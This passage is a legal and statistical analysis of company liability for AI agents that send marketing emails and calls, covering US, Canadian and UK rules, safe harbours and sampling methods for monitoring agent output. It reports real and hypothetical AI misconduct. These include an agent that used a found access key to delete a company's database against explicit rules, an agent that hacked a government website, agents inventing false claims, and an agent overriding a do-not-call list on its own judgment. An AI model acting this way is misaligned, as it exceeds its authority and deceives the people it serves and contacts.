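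The problem lies in the first two steps, which apply only to persons and firms. Easterbrook relied on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law, which describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, an AI agent cannot be a legal agent, and agency law applies to it only by analogy.

This does little to help the organisation. Dish could at least argue that someone else had placed the calls, since each retailer was a separate business with its own staff. If the AI agent is only an instrument, the heating firm placed the calls itself. Easterbrook's doubt about "cause" is also much weaker here, because no independent business decided to break the law after the firm gave its instruction.

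When a company hires a vendor to run the AI agent, ordinary agency law can apply directly because the vendor is a firm. Whether the vendor is the company's legal agent depends on how much control the company has over it. Recipients often cannot tell whether a company or its vendor is behind a call. Lamb v. Mortgage One Funding, a proposed class action filed in a Michigan federal court on 24 February 2026, covers both possibilities. The complaint alleges that a mortgage lender, or telemarketers acting for it, phoned people's mobiles without their written consent, using an artificial voice to offer refinancing. Mortgage Professional America's *Artificial voice cold calls spark class action against mortgage lender* adds that the voice allegedly mimicked a real person.

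The complaint alleges total damages of more than $5 million, or over 10,000 calls at $500 each. But $5 million is also a common threshold for bringing class actions in federal court, so the figure may not be a real estimate. Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* (2026) reported on 27 February that the lender had not yet publicly responded, and no ruling appears to have been reported since. A similar suit in Texas, described in Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*, accuses three affiliated law firms of using AI-generated calls to find clients.

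### Tool, legal agent or careless company

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects much uncertainty about which legal framework courts will apply to AI agents. For messages, the main options are to treat the AI agent as a tool, to treat it like a legal agent, or to ask whether the company was negligent. These options often, but not always, lead to the same result.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson endorsed the tool view at a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, on 25 September 2026, when he was asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health website. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the man who wielded the hammer" should face the consequences. Ferguson rejected the idea that AI agents break loose or have desires of their own. He said that when companies have claimed that one did, the logs later showed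 that it had followed instructions. *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) takes his position to cover businesses that use AI agents as well as those that develop them.

These remarks show how the FTC is likely to approach a case, but they are not law. The consultant Brinsa (2026) makes this point in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* and describes an incident that fits Ferguson's account badly. In April 2026 an AI agent was working on software for PocketOS, a small company that serves car rental businesses, when it ran into a login problem. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database. This took about nine seconds and broke explicit safety rules. Nobody had told the agent to delete the database, though the company had left the key where the agent could find it.

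A hammer does not look for nails by itself, so comparing an AI agent to a hammer explains least when the agent acts on its own, which is when a company most wants an excuse. The agent can still be treated as a tool in these cases. If a dialling machine malfunctions and phones the wrong numbers, the company that runs it has made those calls, whether or not it wanted them. That conclusion does not depend on what Ferguson said about instructions.

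His version of the tool view is also more lenient toward the tool's maker. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he dissented from an order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, partly because the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew or had reason to know that customers would use the service unlawfully, according to Holland & Knight (2026). That leaves the company that deploys an AI agent as the most obvious target for enforcement.

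US law on electronic contracts already comes close to the tool view. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts "without review or action by an individual". Such a program can form a binding contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed its actions. Despite the name, it is not a legal agent. The official comments treat it as its user's tool and attribute its actions to that user.

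The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more limited. It protects a contract from being challenged solely because an electronic agent was involved in making it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it does not specify when an action is attributable. Both statutes deal with transactions and records. They support the idea that an unread message can bind a company, but they do not address whether the company was allowed to contact the recipient.

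In negligence law, liability depends on whether the company took reasonable care. The best-known example is Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days, but Air Canada did not allow claims after travel. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal called this argument remarkable because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website.

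The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal had little evidence about what Air Canada had done to check the chatbot. A case against a company that could show thorough testing and monitoring would be a better test of the negligence approach, and the company might win. Under the TCPA's consent rule for artificial voices, the same company would still owe $500 per unlawful call, because liability under that rule does not depend on how careful the caller was.

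### An AI agent that emails 4,500 strangers

Suppose the heating firm tells its AI agent to email 100 customers whose contracts are about to end, and the agent also emails 4,500 people who have never heard of the firm. The numbers are roughly the same as in Bridgeview, and the firm would want the same result.

If a court treated the AI agent like a legal agent, the firm might have a defence, because its instruction named 100 customers and nobody authorised messages to anyone else. The firm would lose this defence if it found out about the extra messages, did nothing and kept the new business, because a principal that knowingly keeps the gains from its legal agent's unlawful acts is liable for those acts.

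There are good reasons not to follow Bridgeview here. Recipients of the extra faxes in that case could sue the marketing firm, but nobody can sue an AI agent, so if the heating firm is not responsible for the 4,500 emails, perhaps no one is. The extra faxes were also useless to the hearing-aid business, whereas some of the 4,500 strangers may live in the heating firm's area and buy a plan. Under CAN-SPAM, the heating firm has originated all 4,600 emails, and the definition has no exception for emails it did not want.

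Asking whether the firm took enough care leads to a similar answer. The firm could have set its sending tool to refuse any address outside a list of 100. If it relied on a sentence in the instruction instead, it took a risk it could easily have avoided. The PocketOS incident suggests that it is sensible to judge an AI agent's authority by what the company enabled it to do as well as what the company told it to do. By that measure, the 4,500 emails were within the agent's authority.

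The cost of this mistake would depend on the type of message and the country. In the United States, the mistake would be embarrassing but lawful if each email met CAN-SPAM's requirements. In Canada, strangers who received the email would have grounds for complaint under CASL, and the firm could try to prove due diligence in its defence. If the AI agent had instead phoned the 4,500 people with a synthetic voice, minimum damages under the TCPA would be $2.25 million.

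The firm has a better defence if an outsider hijacked the AI agent through prompt injection and used it to advertise something else. Easterbrook noted that principals are not liable for acts that serve the legal agent's own wishes at the principal's expense, and emails that serve an attacker have even less to do with the firm's business. The firm might still have to explain why the attack was so easy.

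### A false promise to a permitted recipient

In the other hard case, the firm has the right to email a customer, but its AI agent writes to her about a renewal and promises a free boiler repair that the firm does not offer.

Bridgeview does not help the firm here. The AI agent's job was to write to this customer about her contract, and a false statement made while doing that job falls within it. An instruction never to promise anything outside the price list would probably not protect the firm, just as the instruction to obey the law did not protect Dish. Agency law also recognizes apparent authority: if the firm gives customers reason to believe that someone speaks for it, they can rely on what that person offers, whatever the firm said in private. An email from the firm's own address about the customer's contract gives her that reason.

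She could not rely on just any promise. A court would be unlikely to enforce an offer of a new boiler for one dollar, because it is so plainly a mistake, and even less likely to if she had coaxed the AI agent into making it. But companies do offer single free repairs. The firm could add a notice that an employee must confirm the AI agent's offers. Unlike Dish's disclaimer, which only the retailers saw, this notice would reach the person relying on the message and might make her reliance less reasonable. It would also make the renewal emails less useful.

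Treating the AI agent as a tool also makes the firm responsible, since the firm then made the promise itself. The firm can avoid responsibility only under the negligence approach, and only if it took real care. That seems harsh on the customer, who may have renewed because of the offer and cannot know how thoroughly the firm tests its software. For promises like this, holding the firm responsible regardless of care is simpler, and it makes the party that can reduce the errors bear the loss.

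### Whether software can know anything

Imputed knowledge is the hardest part of the Dish reasoning to apply to AI agents. The retailers' staff knew they were making calls, and the law imputed that knowledge to Dish. Whether an AI agent knows anything is disputed, and a court that regards it as an instrument has no legal agent whose knowledge it could impute.

What a company knew rarely decides whether it is liable at all. A robocall without consent is unlawful even if the caller honestly believed it had consent. But knowledge still matters for triple damages under the TCPA and for civil penalties under the TSR. Some other laws require intent for any liability. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents for this reason.

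An AI agent in the AI Village wrote that Heifer International was deploying its benefits tool, even though the agent had Heifer's rejection in its memory. If an employee had written that email with the rejection on her desk, most people would say she knew the claim was false. It is less clear that a language model knows this in the same sense, because the text it is given does not reliably control what it writes. Still, the rejection was in the project's records, where a person could have found it.

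Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a related problem in Quoine v. B2C2 (2020). After a fault on the Quoine exchange, trading software bought and sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled the trades. It argued that the trades were invalid because the party that profited must have known of the mistake. No human knew of the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the software. It found that he had not expected anyone to trade at such prices by mistake, and that the cancellation was therefore a breach of contract.

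That approach works for software whose rules a programmer has fixed in advance. No one at the heating firm wrote the sentence about the free repair, or could have predicted it. Its staff know at most that the AI agent sometimes produces false statements. If a court looked only at what they knew about this one email, the firm would never count as knowingly sending a false statement, and it could lower its legal risk by reading fewer of the agent's emails.

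Courts can avoid that result by looking at what the company already had in its files, without deciding what software knows. If a customer replies "stop calling me" and only the AI agent reads it, the company has still received the request at an address that it chose for replies. The same is true of an opt-out in a database that the AI agent failed to check. The test for FTC penalties already supports this approach, since it depends on what "objective circumstances" imply and doesn't require finding a particular employee who knew.

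However, it would be unfair to treat the heating firm as a deliberate liar just because its AI agent had the correct price list and still wrote the wrong price. For a first false promise, the firm should honour the promise or compensate the customer, but a court would have little reason to find that it had acted knowingly. Once several customers have written in about free repairs, a court would have more reason to, because the firm then has the kind of warning that Dish had about Satellite Systems Network.

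## Safe harbours: when an error is excused

A safe harbour excuses a company responsible for an unlawful message if it had required procedures in place or kept violations below a set rate. Under the US rules on sales calls, good procedures can excuse a call to someone on a do-not-call list, and a low enough rate can excuse calls where nobody is on the line when the person answers. CASL's due diligence defence is more general.

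### Procedures that excuse a do-not-call error

The TSR's safe harbour, set out in eCFR's *Abusive telemarketing acts or practices*, protects a seller or telemarketer that can demonstrate all of the following as part of its routine business practice:

1. It has written procedures for obeying the do-not-call rules and has put them into effect.
2. It has trained its personnel in those procedures, and also any outside firm that helps it comply.
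3. It keeps a suppression list of the people who have asked it not to call.
4. It uses a process to prevent calls to anyone on that list or on the national registry, with a copy of the registry no more than 31 days old, and keeps records of the process.
5. It monitors and enforces compliance with the procedures.
6. The unlawful call resulted from error, and not from a failure to obtain the information needed to honour someone's request.

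The original 1995 version required only written procedures, training and a list, and that the call was made in error. The FTC added the process and monitoring requirements in 2003, when it created the national registry. It added the second half of the last item in 2015, so a seller that never collects opt-outs from its call centre cannot describe the resulting calls as errors.

The FTC said in 1995 that it would apply a "rule of reasonableness" and excuse a true error by a company that was complying in a reasonable manner. Numerous supposed errors could be a sign that the company's procedures did not work, and the company could then lose the protection, but the FTC did not say how many errors would be too many.

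The FCC adopted a similar safe harbour in 2003 but left out monitoring and enforcement. The FTC's *Report to Congress Pursuant to the Do Not Call Implementation Act*, from the same year, recommended no action on this difference, because a process that prevents calls to listed numbers would probably include some monitoring anyway. As of July 2026, the FCC's text, in eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, still has no monitoring element. The heating firm is subject to both agencies' rules, so it has to monitor if it wants full protection. A bank that makes its own sales calls is subject only to the FCC's rules and could try to claim the defence without ever having checked a call.

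Both safe harbours are narrow. The FCC's covers calls to numbers on the national registry, but not calls to people on the company's own suppression list. Neither excuses an artificial-voice call to someone who never consented, which is the most expensive mistake an AI agent is likely to make by phone. The TCPA gives companies a separate defence in private do-not-call lawsuits if they took due care to set up reasonable procedures to effectively prevent prohibited calls. For email, CAN-SPAM has no general safe harbour for careful senders, but when a state or an internet access provider sues, the court may reduce the damages if the sender had commercially reasonable procedures to prevent violations.

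### Why Dish could not use the defence

Dish claimed the TSR's safe harbour for calls that it and its hired call centres had made. Myerscough (2014), in *United States of America et al v. Dish Network LLC*, rejected the claim before the trial, mainly for lack of paperwork. Dish had written policies, but none described how it chose the numbers to call or removed those on the registry. Two of its representatives testified about the process, but the only records of it that Dish produced were 116 screenshots, three for each calling campaign. Its own expert stated that the dialling system kept no data trail of how it had created and filtered the lists.

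Dish replied that it had made a good-faith effort. Myerscough held that even under the rule of reasonableness, a company needs evidence that it took steps towards every element, and Dish had no such evidence for the written procedures or the records. The court had also barred Dish from using documents about its call lists that it had failed to hand over earlier in the lawsuit. The ruling therefore shows more about how a company can lose the defence for lack of evidence than about how well Dish's filtering worked.

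The call records suggest Dish's system for honouring do-not-call requests worked imperfectly. Dish's expert counted 903,246 calls to numbers on the internal do-not-call lists of Dish and its call centres. Dish argued that this did not prove it had reached the people who had asked it to stop. The judge pointed out that if Dish's list was unreliable, Dish would lose the safe harbour for that reason too, and all of the roughly 134 million telemarketing calls in its records for 2007 to 2010 would violate the FCC's rule. That rule forbids telemarketing calls unless the company has procedures for keeping a do-not-call list.

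The 903,246 figure is about 0.7% of those 134 million calls. Do-not-call rules have no permitted violation rate, even if a company might consider 0.7% respectable.

### Up to 3% of answered calls

Abandoned calls have a safe harbour. Telemarketers use predictive diallers, which phone more people than there are salespeople free to talk, because most calls go unanswered. Sometimes too many people answer at once, and the telemarketer abandons the calls it cannot connect to a salesperson within two seconds.

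The TSR excuses abandoned calls if the telemarketer abandons no more than 3% of the calls that people answer. The telemarketer must also let the phone ring for 15 seconds or four rings, promptly play a recorded message with the seller's name and number whenever no representative is free, and keep records showing that it met these conditions. The 3% limit applies to each calling campaign as a whole if the campaign lasts less than 30 days, and otherwise to each 30-day period within it.

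Until October 2008, telemarketers had to meet the 3% limit on abandoned calls every day. The FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2008) explains why the agency dropped the daily requirement. A predictive dialler uses the number of people who have answered so far to estimate how many will answer next, and these estimates are less accurate for short lists. If abandoned calls rose suddenly late in the day, there was also no time to bring the average back down. Firms with short lists therefore had to dial by hand or aim well below 3%.

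The statistics support the FTC. Suppose a dialler randomly abandons an average of 2% of answered calls. On a day with 100 answered calls, it has about a one in seven chance of abandoning four or more, which would exceed 3%. Over 10,000 calls, random variation would almost never push the rate above 3%.

But a monthly average can hide a very bad day. Suppose a campaign has 10,000 answered calls in 30 days. On one day, 400 people answer and the dialler abandons 250 of the calls, or 62.5%. If it abandons no others in that period, its rate is 2.5%, and it could abandon another 50 calls without exceeding the limit.

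Consumer groups opposed the change, and several wanted the tolerated rate cut to zero. AARP, which represents older Americans, argued that silent calls frighten people, especially women living alone. A police detective wrote that residents who got many of them filed reports because they thought a particular person was harassing them. The FTC answered that the limit was still 3%, and that the recorded message and caller ID requirements were meant to prevent this kind of fear. That is a fair answer for callers who obey those requirements, but the agency conceded that many of the complaints were about callers who did not.

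The FTC refused the industry's other request, to average abandonment rates across campaigns. Averaging would have let a telemarketer abandon 2% of 9,000 answered calls in a wealthy area and 12% of 1,000 in a poor one, and still report 3%. The FTC thought companies had an obvious financial reason to do this, though they insisted they had none. The FCC allowed such averaging in 2003 but now measures each campaign separately, as the FTC does.

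For this limit, the FTC defines a campaign as the offer of the same good or service for the same seller, regardless of the script's wording. The limit would therefore still apply to a company whose AI agent words every call differently.

The FCC may drop its own limit on abandoned calls. Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* reports that the agency proposed deleting the rule in October 2025. An earlier draft also suggested ending the duty to keep internal do-not-call lists, according to the National Law Review. The FCC's draft order of September 2026 dealt with consent and fraud alerts and left the remaining proposals for later. Even if the FCC drops both rules, companies covered by the TSR would still need an internal do-not-call list and a low abandonment rate to use the TSR's safe harbours.

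### The British measure

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, applied the same limit over a much shorter period. Its policy from 2008 limited callers to abandoning 3% of live calls in any 24 hours, counted by campaign or by call centre. The campaign that abandoned 250 of 400 calls in one day would have far exceeded that limit.

Ofcom also expected callers to add to their count of abandoned calls a reasoned estimate of those their diallers failed to record. Many diallers try to detect answering machines and hang up on them, but they sometimes mistake a person for a machine. The person hears silence, and the dialler does not record an abandoned call. A company that uses software to check its AI agent's messages has the same problem, because its reported fault rate will leave out the faults that the software misses.

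Ofcom removed the 3% figure in a revised policy that took effect in March 2017. Callers had come to treat it as permission to abandon that many calls. Ofcom now decides which cases to pursue based on the harm. British callers therefore have less certainty than American ones, but also less reason to abandon calls up to a set limit.

### Due diligence in Canada

CASL has a general due diligence defence instead of a checklist or a percentage. A sender can use it for any violation but has to prove it. Since R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (1978), Canadian courts have required defendants using this kind of defence to show that they took all reasonable care, or reasonably believed in facts that would have made their conduct innocent. If the heating firm emails a man in Toronto because its database wrongly lists him as a recent customer, the firm may have a defence, provided it had good reason to trust the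 database.

Bulletin 2014-326 from the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission describes what a compliance programme should contain. Senior managers should be involved, and the company should assess its risks, write a policy, keep records, train staff, audit and monitor, handle complaints, and correct or discipline those who break the rules. Smaller businesses can adapt this to their means. A programme can help a company show that it was diligent or that a violation was isolated, but it is not a defence in itself.

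The commission tested such a claim in the case of Compu-Finder, a Quebec company that sold professional training courses. In March 2015 its enforcement staff proposed a penalty of C$1.1 million for emails the company had sent in the summer of 2014, soon after the law took effect. Compu-Finder contested the penalty, arguing among other things that it had exercised due diligence. In October 2017 the commission found that the company had sent 317 emails without consent. Some also contained two unsubscribe links, one of which led to an error message. The commission rejected the due diligence defence because the company had not shown that it took all reasonable steps to avoid the violations, but it cut the penalty to C$200,000. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2020.

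The penalty comes to about C$630 for each of the 317 emails in evidence, compared with about $3.20 per violation that Dish paid in its settlement with the government. Compu-Finder probably sent many more emails, which would make the real difference smaller. Still, a sender that relies on due diligence in Canada can lose a substantial sum over a modest number of messages.

For AI agents, the Canadian defence has an advantage over the American checklist. It depends on whether the company took reasonable care, a test that a tribunal can apply to any technology, and it covers false subject lines and missing consent as well as ignored opt-outs. But the company learns whether its care was sufficient only after something has gone wrong.

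### Whether it is safer not to look

A company's lawyers might object that this monitoring creates evidence against the company that wouldn't otherwise exist. If the heating firm reads its AI agent's messages, it will find violations, and an opponent in court can use each finding to show that the firm knew about the violation.

The Dish case offers some evidence for this worry. A 2008 analysis identified 222,156 calls to registered numbers between 2003 and 2007 that might have been violations. When Dish later asked the court to clear it of liability for its remaining calls, Myerscough cited that analysis as one reason to refuse. The harm to Dish was limited, because the government's own request for judgment relied on later call records.

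The objection overlooks how little ignorance protects a sender. The firm owes $500 for a robocall without consent whether or not anyone has noticed it. Knowledge can triple that amount, but continued ignorance multiplies the number of calls. Suppose the AI agent phones 40 people a month who never consented, and all of them sue:

| What the heating firm does | Calls in a year | Damages |
|---|---|---|
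| Never looks | 480 | $240,000 |
| Finds the problem after a month and fixes it | 40 | $20,000, or $60,000 if tripled |
| Finds it after a month and does nothing | 480 | up to $680,000 |

Looking is dangerous only for a firm that then does nothing. The $680,000 assumes triple damages for the 440 calls after the discovery.

Most recipients never sue, and a cynical firm may count on that. Its protection then comes from their inaction, and its own ignorance of errors adds little. The TSR's safe harbour requires monitoring, so a firm that stays ignorant also gives up that defence, and it would find it hard to show due diligence in Canada.

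The objection is more persuasive for companies that help others make calls. Under the TSR, a company that gives a telemarketer substantial assistance is liable only if it "knows or consciously avoids knowing" of the violations. The FTC chose this standard over "knew or should have known", so a careless supplier can escape liability. A software vendor that inspects its customers' calls may learn of violations it would otherwise have missed. But ignorance no longer protects the vendor once there are warning signs. The FTC meant conscious avoidance to cover cases where nobody can prove actual knowledge but the evidence points to deliberate ignorance. A vendor's decision not to open the recordings after 50 complaints about one customer would be such evidence.

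Companies can reduce the risk by having lawyers direct a review, since legal privilege may keep the lawyers' analysis out of court. Privilege does not protect the messages, however. The emails an AI agent has sent exist even if nobody reads them, and an opponent who obtains them can search them quickly.

### Training an AI agent

The TSR requires a company to train its "personnel", which in ordinary English means people. In AI, "training" means adjusting a model on large amounts of data. The model's developer has usually done this long before the heating firm buys access to it, and without knowing the firm's do-not-call procedures. The firm therefore cannot satisfy the rule by pointing out that its AI agent runs on a well-trained model.

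A firm that uses an AI agent still has to train the employees who write the agent's standing instructions, connect it to the suppression list and decide what happens when a customer complains. If these employees do not know the do-not-call rules, the firm fails the training requirement. A vendor that runs the agent is probably also an "entity assisting in its compliance", so the firm would have to train the vendor's staff too, or at least make sure that they know the procedures.

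For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to staff training is instruction followed by testing. The firm could give it 200 replies in which customers ask not to be contacted again, including indirect requests such as "I'd rather you didn't ring me at home", and count how often it adds the customer to the suppression list. This is better evidence than a training attendance sheet, which shows only who attended. But the result applies only to the model and instructions tested. If the vendor switches to a new model, the firm should run the test again, much as it would train a new employee.

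Even extensive testing does not replace the process that the rule lists separately. The sending tool should still block calls to any number on the suppression list, whatever the AI agent has decided.

### What counts as an error

Courts do not appear to have decided yet when an AI agent's mistake counts as an "error" under these safe harbours. A strict reading would exclude most such mistakes, because a firm that uses a language model knows in advance that the model will misunderstand some customers. On this reading, the firm accepted the resulting violations when it chose to use the model, so they are not errors.

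That reading would exclude even the mistakes the safe harbour exists to excuse, since an employer also knows that its staff will sometimes mistype a phone number. The safe harbour does not require a human to have made the mistake. If speech recognition garbles one customer's request on a bad line, the resulting call looks like a true error, as long as the firm meets the other conditions.

Repeated mistakes are a harder case. If an employee mishears a customer, the next employee will probably hear the next customer correctly. But an AI agent that takes "I'd rather you didn't ring me" to mean only today may make the same mistake with everyone who uses that phrase. The FTC's 1995 explanation suggests that a hundred calls caused by this one misreading would count against the firm, because they show that its procedures are ineffective.

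A more sensible test would be when the firm could have found the cause. The first few calls may deserve to be excused if the firm had tested the AI agent on a reasonable range of phrases, but calls made after a customer complains do not. This test would also give the firm a reason to look for causes instead of handling complaints one by one as Dish did.

Some violations should not be excused even once. For example, an AI agent might see that a customer is on the do-not-call list but call her anyway because it concludes that she would want to know about a discount. An employee who did this would have broken the rule on purpose. Calling it a malfunction should not excuse the firm, because a system that lets the agent overrule the list is hardly a process to prevent such calls.

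### Faults that could bear a tolerated rate

Regulators could in principle tolerate a set rate of other faults by AI agents, as the 3% rule does for abandoned calls. This might work where the reasons for that rule also apply. The FTC regarded abandoned calls as an unavoidable side effect of a technology that lowered costs. Each one usually does little harm, a recorded message can partly make up for it immediately, and the dialler can count them.

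AI agents weaken the original case for the rule, because software can hold many conversations at once and nobody has to wait for an available salesperson. It is also unclear how the rule applies to them. Under the FCC's version, a sales call with an artificial voice does not count as abandoned if the person consented in writing and the message starts within two seconds. The TSR refers to a "sales representative", and Myerscough explained that recorded calls once counted as abandoned because no human telemarketer came on the line. If an AI voice is not a representative either, and a live conversation is not a prerecorded message, every answered call would count as abandoned.

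A tolerated rate would suit faults such as a long pause before the AI agent answers, a clumsy sentence, or an unnecessary transfer to an employee. These faults are hard to eliminate and rarely do more than briefly annoy the customer. Pauses and transfers are also easy to count, but a limit on clumsy emails would be difficult to enforce because people disagree about which emails are clumsy. Any limit should apply separately to different groups of customers, for the same reason that the FTC refused to average across campaigns. An AI agent may work well in English and badly in Spanish, and a low overall rate would hide this if few customers speak Spanish.

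The same approach would be wrong for calls to people on a suppression list, because a simple lookup can prevent nearly all of them. It would also be wrong for invented prices and promises. The heating firm sends 40,000 emails a month, so a 3% allowance would permit 1,200 false offers a month. Customers may not realise that an offer is false, whereas people who answer an abandoned call can tell that something has gone wrong, and some customers will spend money because of the false offer.

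Error rates are least useful for rare faults that can do great harm. If a customer writes that she smells gas near her boiler and the AI agent offers her an appointment next Thursday, she is in no less danger because the other 39,999 emails were fine. The firm needs a rule that sends every message about gas to an employee immediately. It also needs an automated test on every message to catch any gas reports that the AI agent tries to answer itself.

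## Sampling: what reading some messages shows about the rest

The heating firm's staff read 500 of the 50,000 messages that its AI agent sends each month. If they pick the 500 at random and find nothing wrong, there may still be faulty messages among the rest. If 50 of the month's messages were faulty, a random 500 would contain none of them about 60% of the time.

### What a clean sample rules out

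If the fault rate is p, a message picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n such messages are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible fault rate after a clean sample is the one at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Surgeons need it when a new operation has gone well 50 times in a row. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article written for surgeons, credits the rule to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. The rule is usually stated with 95% confidence, which means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty samples of size n would contain no failures.

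| Messages read, all clean | Highest plausible fault rate | Faulty messages in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

So the firm could be sending 300 faulty messages a month even though staff found no faults in the 500 they read. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, staff would have to read about 30,000 messages without finding a fault, which would take roughly 1,100 hours. If the firm only wants to know about this month's messages, and not how the AI agent will do next month, reading about 22,500 would be enough, because that is nearly half of the month's messages. The firm can read only 500, so neither option is realistic.

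One faulty message among the 500 raises the limit from 0.6% to about 0.95%. The rule also holds only if readers notice every fault. If they miss one faulty message in five, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75% even when all 500 messages appear clean.

After six clean months, the firm can pool the 3,000 messages it has read, which lowers the limit to 0.1%. This works only if the AI agent has stayed the same. If the vendor switched to a new model in the fourth month, the first three months are evidence about a system the firm no longer uses.

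The upper limit is a cautious figure rather than a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that decisions based on such limits can backfire, and recommend using all the available information. Suppose staff found two faulty messages among the 1,000 they read in the previous two months, and nothing about the AI agent has changed since. If they find none among the 500 they read in the third month, a sensible estimate is 2 in 1,500, or about 67 faulty messages a month. That is a better basis than 0 or 300 for deciding how many employees should handle corrections.

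Sampling is weakest when faults are very rare. If 5 of the 50,000 messages are faulty and each has a 1% chance of being sampled, the sample will miss all five about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). A random sample is therefore very unlikely to catch a single dangerous reply, such as one that offers a customer who smells gas an appointment next Thursday.

### Reading more where the risk is

The firm can learn more from reading the same 500 messages if it divides the month's messages into groups and samples each separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose 1,000 of the month's messages are in Spanish. A simple random sample of 500 would contain about ten of them, and even if all ten had no faults, up to 26% of the Spanish messages could be faulty. If staff instead read 100 Spanish messages and 400 others and found no faults, up to about 3% of the Spanish messages and 0.75% of the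 rest could be faulty.

The firm then has to weight the results by the size of each group. If two of the 100 Spanish messages are faulty and the rest of the sample is clean, the best estimate is 2% of 1,000, or 20 faulty messages in the whole month. Dividing two by 500 and applying the result to all 50,000 messages would give 200, ten times too many.

Staff can also read a larger share of the messages that look risky. Say 5,000 messages mention a discount or a free service. Staff could read 250 of these and 250 of the other 45,000. Each faulty message they found in the risky group would then stand for 20 faulty messages in that group, and each one they found in the rest would stand for 180.

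Pinterest, the image-sharing site, does this by setting a separate selection probability for each item in a daily random sample, as described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The probability depends on how many views the item got and on a risk score from existing safety software. The calculation gives less weight to items that had a high chance of selection, so favouring risky items does not inflate the estimate. For the same number of reviewed items, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

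This weighting can be too steep. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the risk score made the margin of error 46% narrower. Much steeper weighting made the margin almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did, because a few items with little chance of selection dominated the result. The heating firm would have a smaller version of this problem, since one faulty message in its low-risk group would add 180 to the estimate.

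An inaccurate risk score mostly makes the estimate less precise, but does not bias it as long as every message has some chance of selection. If the software never selects messages it scores as safe, no later adjustment can reveal the faults among them.

### Faults that come in batches

The rule of three assumes that events are independent and have a constant probability (O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract). An AI agent's faults are often not independent. One badly worded instruction affects every message written under it, and a new model version may misinterpret a phrase the old one handled correctly. In the AI Village, a false claim about one charity spread through the AI agents' shared notes into dozens of emails.

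A random sample from the whole month still gives a valid limit for that month even when faults cluster, because every message has the same chance of selection. The limit is not valid if staff read 500 messages from one quiet day, or if the firm applies March's sample to a new promotion in April.

When faults are bunched, staff also learn less from reading many messages in one batch. If a fault affects either every message in a batch or none, reading 20 messages from each of 25 batches shows no more than reading one from each. Even if all 500 messages are clean, up to 11% of the firm's batches could be faulty.

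But bunching makes faults easier to find when staff know which batch to check. Suppose the firm gives its AI agent a new instruction, the agent writes 250 emails under it, and 20% of them are faulty. The monthly sample of 500 would include at least one of these 50 faulty emails only 39% of the time. If staff read 25 emails from the new batch instead, they would find at least one faulty email 99.6% of the time, since the chance that all 25 are clean is 0.8²⁵, or 0.4%.

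It is best to have the AI agent draft all 250 emails, pick 25 at random and send the batch only after someone has read those 25. Reading the first 25 would be less reliable, because some AI agents in the AI Village wrote accurate emails at first and later invented facts. For calls, the firm could place 25 under a new instruction and review them before allowing more.

This check is meant to catch common faults. Even if 25 emails have no faults, the overall fault rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, so the firm still needs its monthly sample.

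### How call centres and factories sample

Call centres were recording and reviewing conversations long before AI agents started having them. A supervisor typically scores a few calls per employee each month against a checklist and discusses them with the employee. If an employee makes the same mistake in one call out of ten, a supervisor who listens to five calls has a 59% chance of missing it. That may be good enough for coaching, because the supervisor can also ask the employee how they handle such calls.

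A review quota per employee makes little sense for an AI agent. The heating firm's agent makes all 10,000 of the firm's monthly calls, so reviewing five calls per "employee" would mean reviewing five in total. The number of calls reviewed should depend on the rate the firm wants to rule out and on how many separate instructions and model versions are in use.

Factory inspectors can calculate how many clean items they need with the formula n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence level and R is the share of good items they want to demonstrate (Jose, 2023). To be 95% confident that at least 95% of the items are good, an inspector needs 59 clean ones. The rule of three, which approximates this formula, gives 60.

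In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a random sample from a delivery and accepts the whole delivery if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. A widely used international standard, ISO 2859-1, prescribes a sample of 500 for an ordinary delivery of 50,000 items. A buyer who tolerates about 1% defects accepts the delivery if the sample contains at most ten defects.

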